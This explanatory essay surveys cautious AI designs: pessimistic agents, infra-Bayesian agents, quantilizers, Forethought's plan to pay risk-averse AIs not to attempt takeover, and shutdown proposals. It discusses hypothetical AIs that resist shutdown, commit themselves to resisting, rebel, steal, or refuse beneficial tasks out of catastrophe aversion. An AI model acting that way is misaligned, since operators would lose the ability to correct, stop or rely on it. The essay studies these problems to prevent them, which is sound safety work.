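Some AI researchers have proposed designs that fix in advance what the AI will assume the worst about. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent considers its most probable models of the world and assumes that the one predicting the worst outcome is true. An infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst about whatever its hypotheses leave open. A quantilizer guards against harms that its goal leaves out.

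### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealized reinforcement learner that has a mentor, who could be a person or a policy that the designers already trust. The agent starts with prior probabilities over a list of world-models. A world-model takes everything that has happened so far, plus the agent's next action, and gives the probability of each possible observation and reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. At every step, the agent does the following:

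1. It updates the probability of each world-model by Bayes' rule.
2. It keeps the most probable models, working down from the top, until their total probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 95%.
3. It finds the policy whose lowest expected return over the kept models is highest.
4. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and works out what the mentor would earn in that world. If this beats the value from step 3 by more than a random margin, or if the value from step 3 is zero, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent acts on its own policy.

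Suppose the agent has four models, with probabilities of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%. The usual way of doing a job earns 0.6 under all of them. An untested shortcut earns 0.9 under the two most probable models, 0.1 under the third and 0 under the fourth. The shortcut has the higher expected return, 0.82, so an expected-utility maximizer takes it. With β at 95%, the pessimistic agent keeps three models, values the shortcut at 0.1 and prefers the usual way. With β at 85%, it keeps only two models and prefers the shortcut.

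#### The theorem about unprecedented events

Let E be an event that has never happened, such as an AI disabling its operators' controls. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time, by an action of its own, is at most

(1 − β) / (c·w),

where w is the prior probability of the true world-model and c is a constant that depends on E. As β approaches 1, this goes to zero.

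The proof uses a modified copy of the true world-model in which every reward after E is zero. Until E happens, the two models make the same predictions, so the copy's probability stays at c times that of the true model. As long as the copy's probability is above 1 − β, the agent has to keep the copy, and any policy that would cause E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then picks another policy or, if every policy is worth zero, calls the mentor.

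This can fail only if misleading evidence makes the true model look very improbable. The chance that the true model's probability ever falls to 1/k of its starting value is at most 1/k. Failure requires a fall from the starting value w to (1 − β)/c, so the chance of failure is at most (1 − β)/(cw).

The theorem holds only if the agent's list of world-models includes both the true model and the doctored copy. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by listing every model that a program can run within certain limits on time and memory, and by restricting E to events that a program can detect within slightly tighter limits. The theorem doesn't stop the agent from repeating something that has already happened, or the mentor from causing E. But nobody has to describe E to the agent, or even be able to recognize it. The theorem can therefore cover a first attempt to take control from unpredictable operators,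 which worst-case reasoning might otherwise encourage.

The required pessimism can be extreme. If w is 1% and c is one in a thousand, 1 − β must be one in ten million to keep the risk below 1%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor choose all the actions at first, so that the agent starts with a much higher probability for the true model. If that raised w to 50%, 1 − β could be five in a million.

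#### What the agent gives up

The theorem covers good unprecedented events as well as bad ones, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably leave the first cure for a disease to its mentor. Cohen and Hutter cite a 2003 experiment by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

Cohen and Hutter's own agent does more than imitate its mentor, however. They prove that its policy eventually earns at least as much as the mentor's and that the probability that it calls the mentor falls to zero. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose heads or tails, although heads earns 1 and tails only 0.5. The agent learns to pick heads more than half the time. These results put no limit on how long the agent needs. The agent also can't be run unless its list of models is very simple, so Cohen and Hutter offer it as a guide for approximations.

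The agent's later choices can also conflict with its plans. Suppose we ignore the mentor, and the agent thinks the urn is equally likely to contain 25 or 75 red balls. In the earlier example with the coin and the urn, it would plan to keep its $100 bet on heads but would sell the bet for $40 after hearing whether the coin and the ball agreed. It is a naive chooser because it recalculates its policy at every step without predicting its later choices.

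### Remembering the branches that didn't happen

Cohen and Hutter's guarantees require the agent's list of hypotheses to include the exact truth. The real world contains the agent and other systems at least as complex, so a list that the agent could use is unlikely to include a complete description of the world. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, writing as Diffractor and Vanessa, proposed that a hypothesis should describe only some features of the world. For example, "every other bit is 0" fixes half of a stream of bits and gives no probabilities for the rest. The hypothesis is then the set of all probability distributions that fit the description. The agent has ordinary prior probabilities over its hypotheses, but within each one it values a policy by the worst distribution in the set, as in maxmin expected utility.

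Kosoy and Appel also wanted the agent to carry out its plans. A slightly altered version of their example shows how they achieved this. Someone tosses a fair coin, and the agent sees the result and says "heads" or "tails". It is in one of two environments and has no probabilities for them:

- **Copy:** the agent earns 1 if it names the side that came up and 0 if it doesn't.
- **Reverse:** after tails, the agent earns 0.5 whatever it says. After heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0.1 for saying "heads".

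Before the toss, the plan of always saying "tails" is worth 0.5 in Copy and 0.75 in Reverse, so its worst case is 0.5. Naming the side that comes up is worth 1 in Copy but only 0.3 in Reverse. Always saying "tails" has the best worst case of any plan that doesn't randomize.

Now the coin lands heads. An agent that considers only what it can still earn will say "heads", which breaks its plan. The infra-Bayesian agent also counts what its plan would have earned if the coin had landed tails:

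| After heads | Copy | Reverse | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "heads", counting only this branch | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Say "tails", counting only this branch | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Say "heads", counting both branches | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Say "tails", counting both branches | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

In each sum, the first number is the expected reward from the tails branch and the second is from the heads branch. The totals are the values of the whole plans before the toss, so the agent still prefers to say "tails".

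In general, the agent replaces each probability distribution in the set with a pair (m, b). Here m assigns a weight to each possible history h, and b is a fixed amount of reward. If f(h) is the reward from a history under the agent's policy, the pair gives the policy the value

Σ m(h)f(h) + b,

and the agent uses the lowest value over all the pairs. At the start, m is an ordinary probability distribution and b is zero. When the agent observes something, it makes two changes to each pair:

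- It removes from m every history that the observation rules out, without scaling up the rest.
- It adds to b the sum of m(h)f(h) over the histories it removed.

Reward has only moved from one term to the other, so the value of the agent's plan stays the same. The agent then rescales every pair in the same way, which doesn't change its ranking of policies. If the set contains only one distribution, the procedure reduces to Bayes' rule.

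This restores dynamic consistency by giving up separability, as Machina's agent does. The same method lets an infra-Bayesian agent learn whether the coin and the ball agree and still keep its bet, so dilation no longer makes it worse off. But b depends on the agent's rewards and on what it planned to do in the other branches, so an agent with different goals could not simply adopt the first agent's updated beliefs.

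### What infra-Bayesian agents can learn

Researchers have since worked out how well such agents can learn. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, consider an agent that makes T decisions in a row. Each hypothesis gives every action a set of possible outcome distributions, and on each round an adversary who knows the history picks one from the set. The agent's regret is T times the reward that the best action guarantees under a true hypothesis, minus the agent's expected total reward.

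Several hypotheses can be true at once, because each describes only part of the world. An agent with low regret against all of them gets at least roughly the reward that the most favourable true one guarantees. So the agent can stop being defensive about a part of the world once it has learned a pattern there, provided one of its hypotheses describes that pattern.

Appel and Kosoy's algorithm keeps an estimate of how outcomes depend on actions. It randomizes among actions so as to limit its regret under hypotheses that its observations would barely distinguish from that estimate. For tasks with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, its regret over T episodes grows no faster than

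H√(S³AT),

apart from logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound was H²(SAT²)^(1/3). If the number of episodes increases a millionfold, the bound on average regret per episode falls by a factor of 1,000 under the new result and 100 under the old one. However, the algorithm is not computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether an efficient one could learn as fast.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working infra-Bayesian agent, built for problems in which one choice does not affect the next. In the main test, the agent repeatedly pulls one of two levers. One has a 70% chance of giving a reward of 1 and the other has a 30% chance, and the agent has to learn which is which. In risky worlds, the lever with the 70% chance also has a small chance of causing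 a loss of 1,000.

The infra-Bayesian agent assigns no probability to being in a risky world and prepares for both kinds. Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesian agents that always pull the lever with the higher expected reward:

| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
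| 99% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

When most worlds are safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's regret is about a hundred times the Bayesian's. An agent would have a regret of 39.6 if it pulled the worse lever 99 times. If we treat the median regrets as typical of risky and safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent does better than a Bayesian that expects 1% of worlds to be risky when more than about 6% are.

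The experiment shows that pessimism can protect an agent from a badly mistaken prior, but not that it beats a sensible prior, since the well-informed Bayesian did just as well in risky worlds. The reported regrets imply that the trap reduces reward by about 10 per pull on average, while the better lever yields only 0.4 more. A Bayesian that gave risky worlds a probability of just 5% would therefore also avoid the trapped lever once it knew which lever yielded more.

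Infra-Bayesian agents still depend on a designer's choice of hypotheses. A hypothesis that leaves too little open may be false, while one that leaves too much open may give every action the same terrible worst case, so that the agent has no basis for choosing. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, an introduction by Brittany Gelb, describes one compromise. The agent merges many detailed states into a few coarse ones and leaves the movements between them partly open, and its guarantees still hold in the detailed world. It remains uncertain whether hypotheses simple enough to compute with can be informative enough to guide an agent in the real world. Aryal and colleagues' agent handles only small sets of hypotheses, and its worst-case regret grows in proportion to time.

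### Quantilizers

The designs so far deal with an AI that may be wrong about the world. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer addresses an AI whose goal is wrong because it leaves out something people care about. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the proposal, gives the example of an AI that tries to make money on the stock market and whose goal doesn't include avoiding a crash. A maximizer is dangerous here because it will pick the most profitable action, however strange.

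A quantilizer starts from a base distribution D over actions, such as the actions a competent person might take. It ranks the actions by expected utility and keeps the best ones, up to a total probability of q under D. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to its probability under D. With q at 10%, it draws at random from the best tenth of what the person might do.

Let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer picks action a. It drops some actions and divides the probabilities of the others by q, so Q(a) is never more than D(a)/q. Now let c(a) be a hidden cost, which can be anything that is never negative. Multiplying by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

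Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a).

The expected hidden harm is therefore at most 1/q times what it would be if the AI drew its actions from D. If one in 10,000 of the person's actions would crash the market, a quantilizer with q at 10% causes a crash at most once in 1,000 choices, while a maximizer could cause one every time.

The quantilizer is also the best possible strategy for a particular worst case. Suppose designers know only that D has an expected hidden cost of at most 1. If a strategy picks each action a with probability S(a), an adversary can do the most damage by giving a cost of 1/D(a) to the action with the highest ratio S(a)/D(a), which makes the expected cost equal to that ratio. To keep the expected cost to at most 1/q whatever the adversary does, the strategy must never pick an action more than 1/q times as often as D does. The quantilizer has the highest expected utility under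 this limit because it gives the best action as much probability as the limit allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

#### Whether a quantilizer breaks independence

The quantilizer ranks actions by expected utility, and that ranking satisfies independence, but the quantilizer doesn't always choose the action it ranks highest. Suppose q is 50%, the base distribution gives every available action the same probability, and the agent ranks A above B. If A and B are the only options, it always picks A. If we add a third option worse than both, each has a base probability of one third, so the best half consists of A and part of B, and the quantilizer picks B a third of the time. An agent that simply preferred A to B would never pick B when A was available, so the quantilizer's choices between actions don't come from a preference ordering of the kind the axiom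 is about.

We can rank strategies instead of actions. Strategies that respect the limit are ranked by expected utility, and those that break it rank below all of them. This ordering violates independence. Suppose A is worth 10 and B is worth 5, with base probabilities of 25% and 75%, and q is still 50%. The limit allows A at most half the time, so "always B" ranks above "always A". Now mix each strategy equally with "always B". Mixing "always B" with itself changes nothing, so the result is still worth 5. Mixing "always A" with "always B" picks A half the time, which the limit allows, and is worth 7.5. The preference reverses because randomizing hedges against hidden harms, much as a coin toss hedges against an ambiguous urn.

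#### The price of staying close to the base

A quantilizer is useful only if the base distribution contains good actions. If one in a million of a person's possible plans would solve a problem, a quantilizer with q at 10% picks such a plan at most once in 100,000 tries. To pick one every time, it needs q to be one in a million, which raises the bound on hidden harm to a million times the base level.

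Long tasks make this worse. If the agent quantilizes each of ten steps separately with q at 10%, it could follow a harmful sequence of actions up to ten billion times as often as the base distribution would. Quantilizing whole plans keeps that limit at ten times, but designers then need a trustworthy distribution over whole plans. This resembles the problem of choosing models, because ten times the expected harm of a bad base distribution may still be unacceptable.

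Developers can get a similar guarantee from a language model by sampling N answers and keeping the one that scores highest. This procedure can return a given answer only if it is among the N samples, so it returns that answer at most N times as often as the model alone would. The expected hidden harm is therefore at most N times what it would be with the model alone.

A common fine-tuning method gives a weaker guarantee because it penalizes the average of ln(Q(a)/D(a)) over the trained model's choices, where D is now the original model. Taylor's bound requires a limit on Q(a)/D(a) for every action, which a limit on the average doesn't provide. For a quantilizer with q at 10%, the average is ln 10, or about 2.3. Another policy with the same average could take an action with a base probability of one in a million about 20% of the time, whereas the quantilizer would take it at most 0.001% of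 the time.

LessWrong's page on *Quantilization*, last edited in 2024, calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Forethought has proposed risk-averse AIs, and in a 2026 reply to a reader of the proposal, it said that how to train such an AI is an open problem.

### The objection from unlikely catastrophes

In *Knightian uncertainty*, an essay against maxmin expected utility, Nate Soares argues that nobody can plan for the true worst case, because there is always some tiny chance that the world is about to become a place of endless torture, whatever anyone does. A worst-case rule must ignore some possibilities to be usable, and Soares thinks the choice of which ones to ignore is arbitrary.

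The pessimistic agent uses a threshold, β, to decide which models to keep. If it keeps a model in which every action leads to zero reward, all its policies have a worst-case value of zero and the mentor decides. Cohen and Hutter prove that this happens only a finite number of times if the real rewards never fall below some positive minimum. But their safety theorem makes the problem harder to avoid, because a threshold that excludes only one part in ten million will include many strange models. Two of these might predict disaster, one if the agent presses a certain button and the other if it doesn't. The agent would then probably keep asking its mentor for help, which is safe but not very useful.

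Soares's objection is weaker against infra-Bayesianism when a catastrophe has its own hypothesis and prior probability. Suppose the agent gives a 5% probability to a hypothesis under which it earns nothing whatever it does. An action worth V under its other hypotheses is then worth 0.95V overall. Every action loses the same share of its value, so the catastrophe doesn't affect the agent's choice. A catastrophe the agent could prevent does matter to the choice, but only in proportion to its probability. The objection still applies if the designer includes the catastrophe among the possibilities that a single hypothesis leaves open, since it can then determine the worst case by itself.

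The quantilizer avoids the problem by relying on the base distribution being reasonably safe. If a catastrophe were ten times as bad, the bound on expected harm would be ten times as high, but the quantilizer would behave the same way.

Soares also argues that maxmin agents are not even cautious in the ordinary sense. In one of his examples, the agent faces one of two boxes and doesn't know which. Whichever box it is, the agent must open drawer A or drawer B:

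| | Drawer A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of winning $99,300 | $2 |
| Box 2 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of winning $99,500 | $10 |

Drawer A's expected payout is $3 in the first box and $5 in the second. If the agent has no probabilities for the boxes and its utility is linear in dollars, it values A at $3 and B at $2. It therefore opens A and almost certainly loses $1,000. This is a good reason not to rely on maxmin for protection against known risks. But a maxmin agent can have a concave utility function, which would make it choose B.

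Another complaint is that a maxmin agent never stops playing defensively, however favourable its environment is. In one of Aryal and colleagues' experiments, the agent knows only that one lever pays with a probability between 30% and 70% and that the other pays with a probability between 40% and 80%, and these probabilities can change every round. It always pulls the second lever, which guarantees it an average of at least 0.4, and would not switch even if the first lever kept paying more. That makes sense if an adversary might be baiting the agent, but it wastes money if nobody is.

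The defensiveness arises because the hypothesis allows for the past having no bearing on the future. An infra-Bayesian agent that also had a hypothesis with fixed probabilities could learn from the levers. The pessimistic agent also becomes less defensive, because all the models it keeps eventually predict correctly what will happen under its own policy. They may still disagree about actions it never tries, which keeps the agent cautious about novelty.

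Soares would put all of an agent's caution into its utilities and let it maximize expected utility. This is a good approach to losses that a designer can describe and quantify, but it doesn't help with a harm that nobody thought to include, because the utility function attaches no penalty to it. The pessimistic agent's theorem and the quantilizer's bound both cover such harms, but they rely on a mentor or a base distribution that already avoids them.

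## Cautious agents that keep the axiom

A designer can put all of an agent's caution into its utility function, as Soares recommends, and keep the rest of expected utility theory unchanged. Forethought published the most detailed plan of this kind in June 2026. Developers would train AI systems to care very little about resources beyond a modest amount, and would pay them for their work. If a system turned out to have the wrong goals, it should still prefer a likely small payment to an uncertain takeover.

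### Paying an AI not to rebel

Suppose an AI wants only to make paperclips and values each one as much as the last, so its utility is linear in resources. If it gets nothing in return for cooperating, it will make hardly any paperclips, so it has little to lose by rebelling. Offering it resources would give it something to lose. But if it thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, it will want more than half the universe in return for cooperating.

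Forethought recommends training towards constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future pay, and α sets how cautious the AI is. Utility rises from 0 toward 1 without reaching it. With α = 0.01, $500 gives a utility of 0.993, so any additional wealth, however large, can add less than 0.007.

In the main example, the AI has a 50% chance of successful takeover and ends up with nothing if it fails. If it cooperates, it thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep their promise to pay it x dollars, and otherwise it gets nothing. Rebelling is worth almost 0.5, however large the prize. Cooperating is worth 0.51(1 − e^(−0.01x)), which is more than 0.5 if

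x > 100 ln(0.51/0.01) ≈ 393.18.

A promise of $394 is therefore enough. More generally, if p is the chance of payment and q the chance of takeover, the payment must exceed

(1/α) ln[p/(p − q)].

If the AI discounts future money at 10% a year, $394 is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day. Forethought suggests paying every running copy far more than this, in case developers have misjudged the AI's caution or its trust in them. It adds that AIs may deserve decent pay.

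Paying an AI could also get it to work honestly. Suppose a piece of safety research would lower the AI's chance of takeover from 50% to 49%. An AI with linear utility would want almost 2% of the universe in return for doing it, while the CARA agent would want $1.99.

Paying a much less cautious AI not to rebel could still be affordable. With α = 0.000001, the AI is about as happy with a sure $1,000 as with an even chance of $2,001 or nothing, yet $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day, would be enough.

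An AI this careful with its own money need not be careful with its user's money. Suppose a project earns the user a fraction G of the largest possible profit, and the AI, which starts with nothing, receives −100 ln(1 − G/2) dollars. With α = 0.01, the AI's utility is G/2, so it maximizes its expected utility by maximizing the user's expected profit. It therefore takes the same risks as a risk-neutral employee.

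Forethought would use the same device in training. Developers would pay the AI during ordinary reinforcement learning, setting each payment so that the AI's gain in utility is proportional to its reward. Training for a higher expected reward would then also train for a higher expected CARA utility. The method needs tasks with more than two possible results, because when a task can only succeed or fail, agents will maximize the chance of success whatever their attitude to risk.

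### What lowers the price

Comparing four agents shows how much the decision rule matters. Two have linear utility and two have CARA utility with α = 0.01. In each pair, one agent maximizes expected utility and the other squares probabilities, like the p² agent. The table gives the payment each agent would need, where W is the value of a successful takeover.

| Decision rule | 51% chance of payment, 50% chance of takeover | 90% chance of payment, 10% chance of takeover |
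|---|---|---|
| Linear utility | 0.98W | 0.11W |
| Linear utility, r(p) = p² | 0.96W | 0.012W |
| CARA | $394 | $12 |
| CARA, r(p) = p² | $325 | $1.24 |

In the first case, an agent with linear utility that breaks the independence axiom by squaring probabilities would still need 96% of the universe to forgo takeover, which is 2% of the universe less than if it kept the axiom. With constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), the agent would need $394 if it kept the axiom and $69 less if it broke it. Squaring probabilities reduces the required payment more when takeover is unlikely to succeed, but with linear utility the payment is still proportional to W.

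CARA matters here because its utility has an upper limit. An expected-utility maximizer with u = √w is also risk-averse, but its utility has no upper limit, and it needs 0.96W, the same as the p² agent with linear utility.

A more pessimistic risk function could lower the price without a limit on utility, but it would make the agent useless. If takeover is worth $100 trillion, an agent with linear utility would need a risk function of about r(p) = p¹³²⁶ to accept $394 in the first case. That agent would value a 99% chance of winning $1 million at less than $2.

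Ambiguity aversion can raise or lower the price. The next table gives the payment that a maxmin agent with the same CARA utility would need if it knew only a range for one of the probabilities.

| Chance of payment | Chance of takeover | Payment needed |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 50% | $394 |
| 51% | 30% to 70% | $89 |
| 30% to 72% | 50% | No amount is enough |

A maximizer that used the midpoint of each range would need $394 in every case. The maxmin agent is easy to buy off when the ambiguity is about its own strength, but impossible to buy off when the ambiguity is about whether humans will keep their promises. Forethought's suggestions for building trust would therefore matter even more for a maxmin agent. They include actually paying AIs during training, making legal commitments, and keeping one channel of communication free of fake offers.

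### Why Forethought rejects rank-dependent utility

Forethought considered rank-dependent utility and decided against it, partly because of the money pumps and the arguments from repeated bets and many copies discussed earlier.

The other reasons concern background risk, meaning whatever else might make the agent richer or poorer. Let X be a bet and B an independent background risk. For a CARA agent with wealth w,

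E[u(w + X + B)] = 1 − e^(−αw) · E[e^(−αB)] · E[e^(−αX)].

Only the last factor depends on the bet, so the agent ranks bets in the same order whatever its wealth and whatever other independent risks it faces. The AI therefore does not become more willing to take risks as it gets richer. Among risk-averse agents, only those with CARA have a ranking that is unaffected by wealth and other independent risks.

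The property also makes caution easier to reward. A trainer who offers a CARA agent a bet can tell which answer to reward without knowing what the agent thinks it owns or expects to earn. For the p² agent, the right answer may depend on those expectations. For example, it refuses one of Samuelson's coin tosses, to win $200 or lose $100, but accepts a hundred of them.

The CARA agent with α = 0.01 values one toss at −$35.54. Because the formula multiplies the factors for independent bets, it values a hundred tosses at a hundred times as much, or −$3,554. The agent therefore has no reason to start accepting when the toss is repeated or when many copies of it face independent bets.

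Forethought's method of paying the AI during training would also fail for the p² agent. Expected reward is linear in the probabilities, but the agent's values are not, whatever payment goes with each result, so no payment rule can make it rank every policy by expected reward.

For a developer, these practical reasons are stronger than the objection that violating the axiom is irrational. They would still hold if Buchak were right that a rational agent may use rank-dependent weights.

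### Would an AI keep these preferences?

Forethought argues that CARA preferences are reflectively stable, because an AI with them satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and is immune to the arguments from repetition and copies. This is correct for problems that involve only chance events and the agent's own choices.

Deals with people are different, because people try to predict what the AI will do. Suppose the operators would pay in advance for a month's work, but only if they could tell that the AI would do it. Like the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, they won't trust an agent that considers only what can still happen, because once it has the money it has no reason to work. A CARA agent would therefore want to edit itself to keep such promises. This edit would help the operators, but it shows that satisfying the axioms does not remove every reason for self-modification.

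The AI's attitude to money can also change while its goals stay the same. Suppose its utility is 1 − e^(−0.01n), where n is the number of paperclips it makes, and each paperclip costs $1. If the price rises to $10,000, its α for dollars falls from 0.01 to 0.000001, and the payment needed to prevent a rebellion rises from $394 to $3.94 million. Reflective stability doesn't protect the operators against this, because the AI's values haven't changed.

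An agent with consistent preferences is immune to money pumps, but it might still have other reasons to change those preferences. The CARA agent would pay up to $3,554 to avoid a hundred of Samuelson's tosses, although the series would almost certainly make money. Forethought admits that such preferences seem unwise. A perfect CARA agent would see nothing to correct, but training can only produce an approximation, and an AI that had also absorbed human ideas about sensible risks might decide that its caution was a mistake.

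### Where payment fails

The payment formula works only if the AI thinks payment is more likely than successful takeover. With a 99% chance of payment and a 98% chance of takeover, $460 is enough. If the chance of takeover rises to 98.9%, the required payment is still only $690, but at 99% no payment is enough. Squaring the probabilities does not change this limit, because the p² agent also gives more weight to the likelier result.

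Forethought accepts that its proposal may not work on an extremely powerful AI. It hopes that developers will first make deals with weaker systems, which could reveal their real goals or help to align their successors. Even a strong AI might doubt that it could take over, since any apparent opportunity could be a test. But the most dangerous systems would still require other methods.

An AI can also be too cautious. Suppose it can cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or try to steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. With α = 0.01 it cooperates, but with α above about 0.072 it steals, because it cares so little about anything beyond the first few dollars.

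CARA utility has an upper limit but no lower one, which makes the agent extremely concerned about catastrophes. In one of Forethought's examples, an AI wants blue paperclips and hates red ones. Its utility is 1 − e^(−0.01s), where s is the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red ones. Two thousand red paperclips have a utility of about −485 million, so a one-in-100-million chance of them lowers the AI's expected utility by about 4.85. No number of blue paperclips can raise its utility above 1, so the AI would give up a near-certainty of unlimited blue paperclips to avoid that risk.

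This concern could make an AI disobey instructions. If it valued only human welfare, it might refuse a task that would almost certainly do great good but slightly raise the chance of a terrible future. Forethought notes that such an AI might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a worse fate.

Payment helps because the AI can spend the money to make a catastrophe less bad. If it is 90% sure it could do this, it will follow instructions that make catastrophe up to about ten times as likely, since it would fail to mitigate only a tenth of the catastrophes. To tolerate a thousandfold increase, it would need to be 99.9% sure. Forethought accepts that this does not fully solve the problem and advises against combining CARA with the goal of maximizing welfare. Setting a lower bound on utility would limit the concern about catastrophes, but the AI's choices would then depend on its wealth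 and background risk again.

A related worry is that cooperation isn't safe from the AI's point of view. If it cares about how many paperclips the world will eventually contain, even a small purchase could have unpredictable effects over centuries, and taking over would give it more control. Forethought shows that this uncertainty hardly changes how much the AI must be paid to cooperate. In an example where successful rebellion yields 1,000 paperclips, the AI needs enough money for 392.95 paperclips if there is no long-run uncertainty, and enough for 393.18 however large the uncertainty is. The result assumes that the same independent uncertainty is added to every outcome except successful takeover.

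Other problems on Forethought's list depend on empirical facts about training. Teaching an AI to avoid risk might also make it timid or prone to regret lost bets, and caution learned on small bets might not extend to a chance of taking over the world. Outsiders might try to hire the AI, although a CARA agent will turn down even an offer of the universe if it trusts the outsider less than it trusts its operators.

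### Giving up completeness

Elliott Thornley's shutdown proposal relaxes completeness. He would train agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is the whole course of an agent's existence up to its shutdown. Faced with a short trajectory and a long one, the agent has no preference and picks at random, however good or bad either is. This lack of preference differs from indifference, because an indifferent agent would prefer the short trajectory if it were made slightly better.

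*Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes a 2026 test in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to collect coins in simple grid worlds, where pressing a button made the game last longer. Their reward function discouraged an agent from repeatedly choosing the same game length. The agents learned to choose each length about equally often and to collect nearly as many coins as each length allowed.

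An AI can rarely choose exactly how long it will run before shutdown. It might be shut down early or late whatever it does, and resisting only changes the chances. Thornley therefore adds a rule called neutrality. If one option is better given early shutdown and better given late shutdown, the agent takes it, regardless of how the options affect the chance of each. Resisting usually makes both cases slightly worse because it uses up resources, so the agent allows shutdown.

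Neutrality breaks the independence axiom. Each entry in the table below gives the chance of a given length and the expected utility if that length occurs. Resisting lowers expected utility by 0.1, and Z is a third lottery.

| | Early shutdown | Late shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 80%, worth 2 | 20%, worth 5 |
| Resist | 20%, worth 1.9 | 80%, worth 4.9 |
| Z | 50%, worth 10 | 50%, worth 0 |
| Even mixture of "allow" and Z | 65%, worth 5.08 | 35%, worth 1.43 |
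| Even mixture of "resist" and Z | 35%, worth 7.69 | 65%, worth 3.02 |

An expected-utility maximizer would resist, because resisting raises its expected utility from 2.6 to 4.3. The neutral agent allows shutdown, because allowing is better in both columns. But once each option is mixed with Z, the mixture with "resist" is better in both columns, so the agent's preference reverses. This happens because, in the mixture with "resist", a late shutdown is less likely to have come from Z, where it is worth nothing, and an early shutdown is more likely to have come from Z, where it is worth 10.

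The reversal creates the same hazard as the p² agent's changes of mind. Suppose a fair coin will decide whether the agent gets the choice about shutdown or gets Z. The agent will allow shutdown if it gets the choice, but before the toss it would give up more than 1.5 in utility to commit itself to resisting. Thornley recognises that such agents can have reasons to commit themselves, but he expects this to be a minor problem because commitments use up resources and those that use the fewest would be easy for people to notice. The numbers here exaggerate the effect, but operators would still need to watch for such commitments.

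An agent can have preferences only between trajectories of the same length and still satisfy independence. For example, it could compare two lotteries only when each length is as likely under one as under the other, and rank those lotteries by expected utility. But it would then have no preference between allowing shutdown and resisting it, and might resist at random. Adding neutrality, the rule that stops the agent from resisting, violates independence.

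### A conflict between independence and dominance

Thornley also relies on negative dominance to get from trajectories to lotteries. Under this principle, an agent should prefer one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. Lederman (2023) proved in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* that this principle conflicts with independence for many agents with incomplete preferences.

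Lederman's example is a consumer who likes apples and oranges but has no settled exchange rate between them. Write (4, −2) for gaining four apples and losing two oranges. The consumer has no preference between this trade and no change, or between (−2, 4) and no change. When a gamble affects only one kind of fruit, they value it at its average. The proof goes as follows:

1. An equal chance of (−4, 0), (4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4) is as good as no change, by independence.
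2. Replacing (−4, 0) with (−4, 4), and (0, −4) with (4, −4), adds fruit without taking any away. By independence, the new lottery is better than no change.
3. An even chance of (0, 4) or (−4, 4) is worth (−2, 4), and an even chance of (4, 0) or (4, −4) is worth (4, −2). By independence, the new lottery is as good as a coin toss between (−2, 4) and (4, −2).

The consumer therefore prefers the coin toss to no change, even though they don't prefer either of its outcomes to no change. Lederman develops a theory that keeps negative dominance and drops independence. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) argues that people who think some options are incomparable would more naturally drop negative dominance than independence.

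Thornley's agents avoid this conflict because no improvement to a short trajectory can make it comparable with a long one. The agent that compares two lotteries only when each trajectory length is equally likely under both satisfies both principles. The conflict arises for an AI that weighs several goals without a fixed exchange rate between them.

### Giving up continuity

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) propose relaxing completeness and continuity. They model a robot that learns a person's preferences from their choices and can then act or defer to the person.

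Benavoli and colleagues argue against completeness because the person a robot is helping may have two goals and be unable to rank options that trade one against the other. If a developer makes the person choose anyway, they may choose differently on different days, and the robot will treat the inconsistency as error. If the robot is also certain of its estimate of what the person wants, it will never defer. Benavoli and colleagues would instead let the person answer that the options are incomparable. A robot that averages each goal over the probabilities, and prefers an option only when that option does better on both goals, satisfies independence but violates negative dominance, as Lederman's consumer does.

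Benavoli and colleagues argue against continuity with the example of a robot that should obey shutdown instructions. A designer could give the robot a bonus for obeying, but the bonus has to exceed anything the robot could gain by disobeying. The more tasks the robot has, the larger the bonus must be. An infinite bonus would make all obedient options equally good, so the robot would have no reason to do its tasks well. They therefore rank options by obedience first and use task value only to break ties. This violates continuity, because no gain on the task can make up for any loss of obedience.

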